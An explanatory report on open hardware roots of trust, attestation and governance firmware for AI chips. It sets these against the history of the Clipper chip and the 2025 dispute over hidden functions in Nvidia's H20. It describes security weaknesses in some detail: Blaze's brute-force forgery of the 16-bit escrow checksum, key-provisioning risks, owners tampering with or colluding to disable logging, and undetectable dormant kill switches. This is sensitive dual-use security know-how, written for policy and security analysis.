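# Open-source hardware roots of trust and auditable firmware for AI chip governance

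## How a chip decides which firmware to trust, and what AI chip rules would ask of it

A root of trust is the small part of a chip that the rest of the chip relies on to check firmware and prove the device's identity. Firmware is the low-level software that runs before and beneath the operating system. Phones, laptops and servers have had both for years, mostly to keep malicious software out. More recently, researchers and legislators have proposed also using them to govern AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models. Governance firmware would report on or limit a chip's use for a regulator or under a treaty.

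Such a rule works only if the parties involved trust the firmware that carries it out, and they do not trust each other. These parties are the regulator, the vendor (the company that designs and sells the chip), the owner (the party that bought it and operates it) and foreign governments, which may be customers, rivals or treaty partners. One proposal is for the vendor to earn their trust through openness, by publishing the design of the root of trust, releasing firmware source code that anyone can rebuild, and keeping a public record of every update. Open root-of-trust projects already exist, including OpenTitan and Caliptra. How much trust they can build depends on what a chip does in the first moments after power-on and who made the parts that do it.

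### One boot, from read-only memory to attestation

To decide which firmware to trust, a chip relies mainly on two cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, typically 256 bits long. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash, so the hash works as a fingerprint. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the secret key computes a signature over the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this secret key signed this exact file. A valid signature proves that the key's holder approved the file, but not that the file is harmless.

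A chip leaves the factory with a small program in read-only memory (ROM) and the vendor's public key, or a hash of it, in one-time fuses. Neither can be rewritten later. When the chip powers on, the processor first runs the ROM program, which loads the first piece of firmware, hashes it and checks its signature against the fused key. If the check fails, the boot stops. Otherwise, the new firmware takes over and checks the next piece in the same way. This process is called secure boot. In a data-centre server, it usually starts with the BIOS or UEFI image and goes on to the operating system's loader and kernel, according to Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency*.

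Secure boot tells a distant party nothing, because it happens entirely inside the machine. For that, the chip needs measurement: each stage records a hash of the next one before starting it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document from the body that sets internet standards, stress that a stage must not be able to alter what the earlier stage recorded about it. A common solution is a register that software can extend but never overwrite:

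new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. Malicious firmware that starts late in the sequence can add entries, but it cannot practically return the register to the value a clean boot would produce.

Attestation turns these records into a signed statement of the chip's identity and the firmware it is running. A remote verifier sends the chip a random number (a nonce), and the chip signs it together with its measurements. The verifier then checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with a list of known-good values. A matching nonce rules out a replay of an old answer. But as Birkholz and colleagues point out, the values in the statement may be much older than the signature. Hashes taken at boot describe what the chip loaded then, and give little information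 about what has happened in its memory since.

AI chips on sale today can already attest to the firmware they run. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's processors, reports that each GPU has a secret identity key in its fuses and that a chain of five certificates links the chip to a root certificate Nvidia signed for itself. The GPU combines its fused secret with firmware measurements to derive the key that signs attestations, so a GPU with different measurements derives a different key. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that in Blackwell's confidential-computing mode, which shields a customer's data from the machine's operator, the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. Governance firmware would use much the same mechanism to serve a party other than the customer.

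The chain of checks that covers the bootloader has to end somewhere, and it ends at the ROM, which nothing measures. Birkholz and colleagues define roots of trust roughly as the components somebody has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. NIST (2016), the US standards agency, calls them "inherently trusted" and concludes that they must be secure by design. The manufacturer typically vouches for them and also supplies the list of known-good measurements. With an Nvidia GPU, one company designs the ROM, signs the firmware and issues the certificates, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* calls the resulting system "difficult to inspect".

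### From readable code to silicon

The ROM and the fuses are physical structures, and several companies have a hand in them before a chip can boot at all.

Engineers first write the chip's logic as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which a trained person can read. It states what each register holds and how data moves between registers on each clock tick. Software then translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections, and the netlist into a layout, the geometric pattern of transistors and wires. The vendor sends the layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips, usually to other companies' designs. The foundry turns the layout into a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip, and machines project these patterns onto a silicon wafer one at a time. The chips are then tested, cut from the wafer and packaged, which for an AI chip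 includes mounting the silicon next to stacks of memory. Key provisioning gives the chip its identity.

| Stage | What exists at the end | Who usually controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RTL | Readable description of the logic | Vendor, plus suppliers of licensed blocks |
| Netlist | Gates and connections | Vendor, with software from a few specialist firms |
| Layout | Geometric pattern | Vendor or a design contractor, with component libraries often from the foundry |
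| Masks | One plate per layer | Foundry or a mask maker |
| Wafer | Working circuits | Foundry |
| Package | Finished, tested chip | Foundry or a packaging contractor |
| Key provisioning | Chip with an identity | Vendor, often in a contractor's plant |

Two companies control most of these stages for leading AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names Nvidia for design and TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, for fabrication. Regulators and the chips' owners control none of the stages.

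Publishing the RTL lets outsiders inspect only the first row of the table. Every later row is a translation that someone could alter. A malicious change made during design or manufacture is called a hardware Trojan. In the *TAME Report*, a group from chip companies, universities and US government bodies wrote that computer security had traditionally treated hardware as an immutable root of trust, until a decade of research found weaknesses that attackers can exploit remotely, through physical access or in the supply chain. NDIA, a US defence industry association, now recommends assuming that no component or supplier is trustworthy by default.

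Key provisioning comes last in the table, but it deserves close scrutiny. If the factory generates a chip's secret key outside the chip and copies it in, the key exists in readable form at some point. Birkholz and colleagues note that protection at that point ranges from secure enclaves in silicon to locked doors, and that the keys protecting the transfer must themselves be provisioned securely, as must the keys protecting those, and so on. A chip that generates its own key avoids much of this risk, but someone could still slip a different public key into the queue and get it certified. They could then sign false attestations that would pass every check described above.

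### Secrecy, publication and trust

The case for open security designs dates back to *La cryptographie militaire* (Kerckhoffs, 1883), published in a French military journal. It listed six requirements for a cipher that an army's officers could share over a long period. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. By secrecy, Kerckhoffs meant hiding the material part of the system (the tables, code dictionaries and machines), not the key. He reasoned that if many people carry a secret apparatus, any engagement may expose it. He wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy if they liked. The modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system must stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

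AI chips are in the same position as that field cipher, because vendors ship them in large numbers and anyone with enough money can buy one and take it apart.

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), made "open design" one of eight principles for protecting data in computers. They argued that many reviewers can examine an open mechanism without weakening it, that sceptical users can check that the system is adequate before relying on it, and that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed design secret. The principle is still taught. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the page in *Principles*, a lecture for a university course on computer security.

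People often conflate two claims here. The first is that security should not depend on secrecy. A designer can follow this fully, by building as if the enemy had the plans, and still publish nothing. The second is that publication gives outsiders grounds for trust. Saltzer and Schroeder make this claim in their remark about the sceptical user, but Kerckhoffs's second requirement does not depend on it. In a footnote, Saltzer and Schroeder report a view common among people used to military security, who accept the first claim but still want the design kept secret because secrecy makes a break-in more expensive and raises the attacker's risk of detection.

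That view is reasonable for an organisation that trusts its own engineers, but it gives no assurance to users who suspect the designer. Many users of governance firmware would have such suspicions, as critics did in 1993 when the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which used a classified cipher called Skipjack.

The principle is also awkward for AI chips because it puts all the secrecy into keys, and Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that the correspondents could change their key at will. A public key burnt into a chip's fuses is nearly permanent. Spare key slots help, but if the matching private key leaks or the wrong people control it, chips already in data centres are hard to fix.

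### What governance firmware would do

O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers, describe several functions. Three matter most here.

The first is verifying location, which US legislators have proposed for exported chips. Servers at known places would send the chip a challenge, the chip would sign its reply with a private key, and the servers would time the exchange. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers narrows the area, but the estimates are coarse because internet routes are indirect and signals travel along them more slowly than light in a vacuum. If a reply is too slow to rule out a forbidden country, the regulator can assume the chip is there. The scheme fails if an owner can read the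 private key, because another chip could then answer from an approved location.

Licensing works more like prepaid credit. A regulator would sign a licence for a set amount of computation, and the chip would count the work done, perhaps in clock cycles, and slow down or stop when the credit ran out. The chip would need the licence issuer's public key in memory that nobody can change. Each licence would name one device, to prevent its use on others, and have a higher serial number than the last, to prevent reuse. Intel already uses a commercial version to unlock processor features for a fee.

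Firmware could keep a simple log, such as a signed count of operations, which would help a regulator whose rules start above a certain amount of training compute. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a more detailed log. At random moments the firmware would pause the chip, copy the part of the AI model in its memory to the owner's own storage, and keep a hash of the copy. An inspector could later ask for the stored copy, and only an unaltered one would reproduce the hash. The owner would also have to supply a record of the training run that explains the copy. This scheme requires vendors to sign only firmware that does the logging, and chips to reject both unsigned firmware and older signed versions that don't log. Nvidia used a similar firmware mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs, which Shavit cites as a precedent.

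None of this necessarily requires new chips. O'Gara and colleagues think some functions could be added through firmware or driver updates that build on the chip's existing secure boot. That would make them quick to introduce, but it also gives owners a reason to care about what an update can do.

### Two directions of trust

Most chip security tries to protect users from outsiders, but O'Gara and colleagues note that here the users themselves could be the attackers. A regulator therefore worries that a chip's owner will tamper with it. Owners keep the chips in their own buildings for years, and some owners are states. Shavit considers it common knowledge among hardware specialists that someone with unlimited physical access can undermine both attestation and signature checks. He proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of chips, since most such attacks damage the chip in ways that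 are hard to hide.

The owner, by contrast, worries that the vendor, or a government behind the vendor, has added undisclosed functions. These might leak trade secrets, log more than the rule allows or switch the chip off from abroad. Chinese authorities raised such suspicions about Nvidia's chips in 2025. Declared functions cause concern too. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025), which catalogues such tools without taking a position on whether they are desirable, warns that chip monitoring could also be used to surveil individuals who use the hardware for legitimate purposes.

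Measures that address one fear can worsen the other. Unreadable keys, tamper-resistant packaging and chips that run only vendor-signed code keep the owner from cheating, but they also keep the owner from looking inside or replacing the firmware with a version built at home. One party can also have both fears. Shavit mentions in a footnote that a chipmaker could collude with the owner to write firmware that quietly disables the logging. A regulator facing another country's chips would then have the owner's problem as well as its own.

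Publishing the full source of a chip's governance firmware only partly addresses the fear of hidden functions. Even if competent reviewers find nothing wrong with the source, they still need to know that the program in the chip was built from it. A reproducible build, in which anyone can turn the same source into a bit-for-bit identical program, can show this for a given file. Showing that a particular chip is running that file is harder. Attestation is meant to do this, but it relies on a ROM and a key that the vendor supplied. A dishonest vendor could make a root of trust that signs the hash of the published firmware while the chip runs something else. Attestation therefore gives real evidence to a regulator who trusts the vendor and suspects the owner, but an owner who suspects the vendor still has to take the vendor's word.

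Publishing the RTL of the root of trust doesn't show whether the foundry built that logic and nothing more. It also leaves out whatever the vendor keeps closed, which is likely to be most of a large AI processor. Reading the code can confirm an owner's fear that a foreign authority could idle a data centre by declining to renew a licence, and publishing the licence check doesn't remove that power. A chip that matches its published code today will also accept any later update with a valid signature, even if nobody has published that update.

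## The Clipper chip and its classified cipher

In 1993 the US government asked the public to trust the Clipper chip, a security chip whose design it kept secret. The chip encrypted telephone calls strongly but let the police decrypt them once they had legal authority for a wiretap. It is a close precedent for governance firmware because in both cases customers would own and operate a device that enforced a government's rule, perhaps against their wishes.

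A telephone encryption device from AT&T, the US telephone company, prompted the plan. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that AT&T announced the device in 1992. It fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES, the US standard cipher, whose design was public. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, hurriedly drew up an alternative. AT&T agreed to switch to it, and in return the government agreed to buy a significant number of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each. The White House announced the scheme on 16 April 1993.

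### Key escrow, step by step

Something held in escrow is left with a third party who hands it over only on an agreed condition. With Clipper, a copy of each chip's key was held in escrow, to be released only for a lawful wiretap. *Key Escrowing Today*, by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, described the system in September 1994. Neither author was neutral, because Denning had reviewed the technology at the government's invitation and Smid managed the programme at NIST. The system used three kinds of key, all 80 bits long.

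| Key | Who had it | What it opened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Session key | The two devices on a call | That call |
| Unit key | One chip, with a copy split between two escrow agents | The session keys that this chip sent in encrypted form |
| Family key | Every chip and every police decryption machine | The outer layer of the access field, including the chip's serial number |

At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a session key, and both used it to encrypt and decrypt the conversation with the Skipjack cipher. Each chip also had to send a 128-bit block, the law enforcement access field, which it built in two layers:

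access field = E[family key]( E[unit key](session key) ‖ serial number ‖ checksum )

Here E[k](x) means x encrypted with key k, and ‖ joins strings as before. The encrypted session key took up 80 bits, the serial number 32 and the checksum 16. The receiving chip tested the checksum and decrypted the call only if it passed. The field was there for anyone lawfully listening in, and the receiving chip had no other use for it because it already had the session key.

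Suppose the police had a wiretap and heard only noise. They fed the recording to a decryption machine that held the family key, and the machine removed the outer layer and displayed the chip's serial number. The police then sent that number, with a certificate of their legal authority, to the two escrow agents, NIST and a division of the Treasury Department. Each agent held one component of the chip's unit key, and

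unit key = component 1 ⊕ component 2

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Either component alone is a random string that reveals nothing about the key. Officers from both agencies carried their components to the police on floppy disks. The machine combined them into the unit key, used that to decrypt the session key, and used the session key to decrypt the call. One unit key was enough to hear both speakers, because both devices used the same session key.

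Denning and Smid list many safeguards, including double-locked safes, numbered tamper-evident packages, audit logs, and a rule that officers from both escrow agents had to be present while a contractor programmed the chips. Most of these were office procedures that the chip did little to enforce. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) required each key component to be "independently generated and stored by an escrow agent". In the system that Denning and Smid describe, the agents supplied random seeds, but one workstation in the programming room generated the unit key and both components. The whole key therefore existed briefly outside the chip, which is also the weakness of factory key provisioning. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study commissioned by Congress, noted the concern that someone could secretly keep a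 copy of every key at this point and never need the escrow agents.

Owners also could not replace a leaked key without buying a new chip. When a Senate subcommittee asked about this, NIST (1994) answered that if a chip could take a new key, users might replace the escrowed one to defeat police access. Fused keys in AI chips create the same conflict between recovering from a leak and preventing owners from swapping keys.

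### Five outsiders and a month of review

Skipjack, the chip's cipher, troubled cryptographers most because the NSA had designed it in secret and classified it. The president had promised that respected outside experts would see the details and report publicly. Five people accepted invitations from NIST's acting director: Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of the research company BBN, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of the computer company Amperif. Some were closer to the project than others, since Sandia is a government-owned laboratory and Maher was already working on using the chip in AT&T's telephone device.

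Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) report in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, dated 28 July, that they met twice, on 21–23 June and 19–21 July. At the first meeting, Skipjack's designer explained the whole algorithm and the reason for each feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described its attempts to break the cipher. Between the meetings, Brickell specified a set of tests, Denning refined them and ran them on a Cray supercomputer at the NSA with programming help from NSA staff, and Kent compared Skipjack with classified NSA ciphers he already knew.

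They based their estimate for a brute-force attack, which tries every key, on a comparison with DES. Skipjack's 80-bit key is 24 bits longer than the DES key, so there are 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as many keys to try. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years, until 2029, for searching Skipjack's keys to cost what searching DES keys did in 1993.

A shortcut attack, which would exploit a flaw in the cipher's structure, is much harder to rule out. In the tests, Skipjack's output looked random and had no correlation with the key or the message. Denning studied differential cryptanalysis, which encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference and follows how the difference spreads. The group concluded that this method could not beat brute force. They saw "no significant risk" of a shortcut attack, including one that exploited a deliberate trapdoor.

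An evaluation on the scale of the NSA's own, or of the public study of DES, would have taken many person-years, and the reviewers wrote that it was "not feasible" in the time they had. They mainly examined the NSA's design and evaluation process instead. According to the NSA, dozens of evaluators had tried to break the cipher, many of them for at least a year. Examining that process was probably the most useful thing five people could do in a month, but their verdict therefore relied heavily on the NSA's description of its own work, and the NSA was the party critics suspected. The reviewers' own tests added less, because a cipher with a well-hidden trapdoor would presumably also pass a randomness test.

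In February 1994 NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) gave the government's response to public comments on the scheme. It went further than their "no significant risk" and stated flatly that Skipjack had no trap doors or known weaknesses. Few of the commenters were likely to accept this. Nearly all of the 298 comments from industry and individuals opposed the standard, and 15 industry organisations and 193 individuals objected specifically to the secret algorithm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of the comments, so the numbers partly reflect a campaign.

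The five reviewers had also begun to examine the access field, the storage of keys and the chip's resistance to reverse engineering. Parts of the escrow system were still being designed, so they left these questions for a final report. There is no public sign that the final report ever appeared. Denning's own article with Smid, more than a year later, cites only the interim report, as does the National Research Council in 1996, and neither mentions a cancellation. The public therefore had an outside opinion on the cipher but none on the parts of the system that were supposed to guarantee police access and prevent its abuse.

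### What the secrecy protected

Brickell and colleagues give two reasons for keeping Skipjack secret. First, a manufacturer who knew the design could build devices that worked with genuine Clipper devices but did not implement the access field properly, giving users the government's strong cipher without police access. Second, Skipjack used design techniques from the ciphers that protect classified information, and anyone who analysed a published copy could learn those techniques. The NSA had therefore classified the algorithm as secret and barred its release to foreign nationals.

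The National Research Council thought this second reason had partly weakened, at least for keeping strong ciphers from foreign targets, because triple DES, a strong cipher that applies DES three times in a row, was already public. But the council also accepted that studying a good cipher in detail can teach people what makes ciphers good, so the NSA may still have had a reason to keep its design secret.

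Neither reason was about protecting the people on the call. The reviewers assumed throughout that an attacker would know the algorithm, and they found that Skipjack's strength "does not depend on the secrecy of the algorithm". The NSA designed Skipjack to remain secure if disclosed but chose to keep it secret, which Kerckhoffs's principle permits. Critics often accuse Clipper of breaking that principle, but they are mistaken about the cipher.

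The charge does fit the escrow function, which relied on a secret design to stop users from evading police access. Denning and Smid explain that anyone who knew the cipher, the family key and the method of creating the access field could build a product that bypassed escrow and still worked with genuine devices in real time. Two of those secrets were parts of the design. The third, the family key, was a poor key by Kerckhoffs's standards, because every chip contained the same one and nobody could change it after programming.

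A classified cipher does not stay secret for long once the chip containing it is on general sale. NIST itself reported an estimate that specialised laboratories would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to defeat the chip's protections. The National Research Council collected estimates of what reverse engineering would take. The lowest was a project for bright graduate students, and the highest was $30 million to $50 million. A government could afford even the highest figure. An AI chip control that relied on hidden logic would have to withstand owners with budgets of that size, who would gain much more by defeating it than someone trying to keep telephone calls private.

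### The 16-bit checksum

Matt Blaze worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T, which was selling Clipper telephones. Most objections to the scheme were political or impossible to settle without classified information, so he looked for a question he could answer by experiment. He asked how the chips made sure users sent a genuine access field.

He could test this because the NSA had given him samples of Tessera, a card that added the same escrow system to a personal computer for uses such as encrypted email. The agency had earlier briefed him and his colleagues and let them post their notes publicly, and it agreed that he could publish what he found. The telephone device had no convenient way to exchange data with the chip inside, but with the card he could write software that sent data to the chip and recorded its output, though he never saw the classified design.

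A receiving chip did not have the other chip's unit key, so it could not check whether the encrypted session key inside an access field was real. It could only test the field's 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, and a computer can try that many candidates without much trouble. Blaze showed that software could use a chip's ordinary functions to find a field that the receiving chip would accept but the police could not use, giving the user the full strength of Skipjack without the escrow.

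His draft reached *The New York Times*, which put the story on its front page in early June 1994. Denning said, "I don't think this undermines the Clipper," and added that it was good to know the vulnerabilities (The New York Times, 1994).

The government replied at once in NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, which pointed out that the technique did not expose users' conversations, as Blaze had also written. The technique was also too slow for telephone calls. Blaze's draft put the delay at 28 minutes, and Denning and Smid later estimated 42. NIST argued that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would find it easier to buy a device without escrow or to encrypt the message with something else first. Government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a user could nullify the access feature with enough effort.

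In a technical fact sheet released with the reply, NIST (1994) explained why the checksum was 16 bits long. Communications engineers disliked long fixed fields because a transmission error could stop a call from connecting, and companies at first opposed having any checksum. They eventually accepted one if the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The session key needed 80 bits, and the designers had raised the serial number from a planned 25 bits to 32 so that several manufacturers could make chips, which left 16 for the checksum. If the serial number had stayed at 25 bits, the checksum could have had 23, and the search that Denning and Smid put at 42 minutes would have taken nearly four days on average.

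Much of this reply was correct. Users lost no privacy, and Denning and Smid note that AT&T's telephone device gave outsiders no way to test candidate fields and timed out if a valid one did not arrive quickly. But an email can be delayed by 42 minutes, and email was one of the card's main purposes. NIST said the NSA had already added safeguards to the production cards, and Denning and Smid mention a counter that could pause or lock a card after too many invalid fields.

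The argument that evaders would simply use another product is harder to reconcile with the case for secrecy. The government had classified Skipjack partly to stop people from building devices that evaded escrow but still worked with genuine ones. Secrecy could not stop people from evading escrow with an incompatible product, so it was useful only against evasion that remained compatible with genuine devices. Blaze had achieved this using the government's own hardware, without knowing the cipher.

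NIST said that the checksum's length had been openly disclosed and that the designers had fully understood this kind of attack from the start, so secrecy did not simply hide the flaw. Outsiders lacked a device to experiment on and a published account of the design compromise. NSA staff had briefed the five reviewers on the access field in June 1993, a year before the story broke, and a final report might well have discussed it. The police forces that would rely on the field were the most exposed. A regulator would be in the same position with governance firmware, and a designer's private judgement that a control is strong enough would be of little use if the regulator could not see the reasoning.

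### Skipjack in public

The government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998, after it had given up on Clipper, and NIST posted the description on its website. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) published their first results the next day in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, after what they described as several hours of analysis.

Skipjack scrambles each 64-bit block in 32 steps called rounds. Cryptographers measure a cipher's safety margin by seeing how many of its rounds they can break. Biham and colleagues could already break 16 rounds faster than by brute force. A week later, *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) described an attack on a version that kept all 32 rounds but omitted 3 of the cipher's 320 XOR operations (the bitwise comparison written ⊕ above). The attack needed about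 500 chosen messages and a few seconds on a personal computer. The researchers concluded that Skipjack lacked a large margin of safety.

Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir then extended the attack on the unaltered design to 31 of the 32 rounds. They used impossible differentials, a technique new to the open literature. The attacker finds a difference between two messages that can never produce a certain other difference later in the cipher. Any guessed key under which the first difference would lead to the second must be wrong, and after enough eliminations few candidates remain. The attack is faster than brute force but far from practical.

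The reviewers' conclusion that Skipjack's strength did not depend on secrecy therefore survived, and nobody has published a practical shortcut against the complete cipher. But their report did not measure how close the cipher came to failing. It gives no results for shortened versions, and a handful of academics produced the first such result within a day of the cipher's publication. The five reviewers are only partly to blame, since impossible differentials were not a standard tool in 1993. Still, a closed review is limited to what a few people knew how to do in one summer, while anyone who later invents a better attack can try it on a published design. The designers may have kept the margin thin deliberately because they knew precisely how many rounds they needed, but outsiders could not distinguish that from luck.

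### What a buyer could check

Even after a perfect review of Skipjack, buyers would still have needed to verify that the chip in their telephone contained it. With DES, a buyer could encrypt random values with a known key and compare the output with that of any other DES product. The National Research Council pointed out that this test requires an independent copy of the algorithm, which Clipper's buyers did not have.

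Denning told the council that the reviewers had compared the output of Clipper chips with a software version of Skipjack supplied for the review. This linked the cipher to actual chips, but only the ones they tested, and the software came from the same government that had designed the cipher. The council imagined that the manufacturer could still put a different algorithm in the chips it sold, or that a chip could behave properly when new and be reprogrammed the first time it contacted another device. The publication of Skipjack in 1998 made it possible for outsiders to run the comparison, though matching outputs would not have revealed what else a chip did.

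Clipper probably failed for reasons other than this lack of assurance. By early 1996 AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of its telephone devices, including models without the Clipper chip. The Clipper-only model went mainly to US government customers. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even with a sound access field. A growing database of everyone's keys was an attractive target for thieves, and Clipper required special hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free.

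Foreign buyers had the least reason to trust the chip, because the classification barred their experts from any review. NIST told the senators that a few technically weaker governments might accept possible American eavesdropping in exchange for protection from nearer enemies, but it did not expect them to become a major market. It was more hopeful about private customers abroad who thought US intelligence would never take an interest in them, such as a pay-television company that only wanted to block viewers who had not paid.

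## The dispute over hidden functions in Nvidia's AI chips

In August 2025 Nvidia cited the Clipper chip while defending itself against China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. On 31 July the regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to reach or control it. Nvidia had built the H20 for Chinese customers, with less computing power than its best chips to meet US export rules. About two weeks before the summons, Nvidia had announced that Washington would let it resume H20 sales.

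The regulator published no technical evidence. It cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and American experts who had supposedly called Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown mature. Members of both parties had indeed introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would require exported AI chips to include a way to detect smuggling. In July the White House's AI Action Plan proposed to explore "new and existing location verification features", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A Chinese official could reasonably read that wording as a sign that some such features already existed, and ask which ones.

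Nvidia answered with a blog post, which Export Compliance Daily covered on 7 August in *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denied that Nvidia's chips had any of the three and argued that they never should. Nvidia said a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compared the feature to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia did not object to optional monitoring software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent.

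Nvidia's post called Clipper a policy and technical failure, but it described the technical failure loosely. It referred to flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with the software, while the flaw Blaze found let users escape police access. The US government had also announced Clipper's escrow function openly, but the Chinese regulator was asking about functions that nobody had announced. Nvidia left out a closer parallel, which is that its buyers can't check what is in the chip, just as Clipper's buyers couldn't.

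Even if Nvidia's denial was entirely true, it covered only the chips and firmware of August 2025. A later signed firmware update could add a kill switch, and Nvidia has already used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining. A buyer therefore has to trust the future conduct of Nvidia and of any government that can give it orders.

### What an outsider can inspect

Nvidia publishes part of the software that runs its accelerators. In 2022 it began releasing the source code of its Linux kernel driver, the program the host computer's operating system uses to control the GPU. Blackwell data-centre chips work only with this open version, but the layers beneath the driver are closed.

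| Part | What Nvidia releases | What an outsider can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel driver on the host | Source code | Read, change and rebuild it |
| CUDA libraries on the host | Mostly finished programs | Watch them run, or work backwards from the machine code |
| Firmware on the GPU | Signed finished programs | Hash them and study the machine code, but not replace them |
| Boot ROM and fused keys | No source or design files | Trust Nvidia, or take a chip apart |
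| Logic and layout | No source or design files | Trust Nvidia, or take a chip apart |

The open driver is useful evidence of what Nvidia's software does on the host. If the driver collected a chip's location and passed it on, someone reading the source could find the code that did this. But recent Nvidia GPUs contain a management processor that does much of the work the driver used to do, and Nvidia releases its firmware only as a signed binary. Someone who rebuilds the driver from source still has to load that binary, and attestation shows only that Nvidia approved it, not what it does. Nvidia contributes to Caliptra, the open root-of-trust project, but that doesn't make the rest of its accelerators open to inspection.

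Owners can also test a chip from the outside, which works fairly well for some suspected functions. A GPU normally reaches the internet only through its host computer and the owner's network, so the owner can record or block its outgoing traffic. A chip in an isolated data centre would therefore have great difficulty secretly reporting its location. The test is weaker in a commercial cloud, where a short extra message is hard to spot among customers' constant encrypted traffic.

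A dormant function is much harder to find. Suppose a chip would shut down on receiving one particular 128-bit number. There are 2¹²⁸ such numbers, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a tester who tried a trillion every second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all. The chip would pass every test until it received the right number. The owner of an isolated cluster could make the number hard to deliver, but a cloud company runs outside customers' data through its chips, and that data could contain the number.

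One reproducible demonstration of a backdoor would therefore disprove Nvidia's denial, but no number of clean tests could confirm it, because the chips might still contain a function that nobody had triggered. This also helps the Chinese regulator, which can maintain its suspicion indefinitely without producing evidence. To narrow the dispute, somebody outside Nvidia would need the firmware's source code, a way to match it to the shipped files, and some evidence about the silicon.

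In its post, Nvidia described "rigorous internal testing, independent validation" and compliance with security standards as the right way to earn trust. The schemes listed on its *Security and Compliance* page include an Indian customs programme, a US cargo security programme and a questionnaire about cloud controls. None of these three involves looking for undeclared functions in a GPU. Nvidia could hire a laboratory to do that under a confidentiality agreement, but its Chinese customers would then be relying on reviewers chosen by the company they suspect, much as with the Skipjack report.

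### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill's lead sponsors in the House are Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster, and Republican Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that it would make export controls more effective and keep advanced chips from China. In the original text, on the website of the House Select Committee on China, the sponsors also reasoned that if chips could help reveal smuggling, the United States could relax some controls and send partner countries larger shipments with less paperwork.

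That first version defined a "chip security mechanism" in one sentence, as any security mechanism based on software, firmware or hardware, or any physical one. Later drafts added examples. The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed in June for the House's annual defence bill lists four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
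- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, or another entity the Commerce Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks in which a trusted server sends the chip a signal and secure software or firmware replies;
- anything else that the Secretary decides can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

"Attestation" here means a company's formal assurance, which doesn't require cryptography. The Secretary may choose different mechanisms for different regions and buyers, and Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that any one of them could be enough. A chip with no governance firmware could therefore comply with the law if inspectors visited and counted it.

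Huizenga's text includes a rule of construction, a clause governing how officials and courts must read the rest. They may not read the section as directing the Secretary to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area.) Nor may they read it as requiring location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The clause does not ban any of these mechanisms. The Secretary keeps all other powers under export control law, and a vendor may still choose to build in a kill switch. The clause should reassure a foreign buyer about this particular law, but it does not establish what is in the chip.

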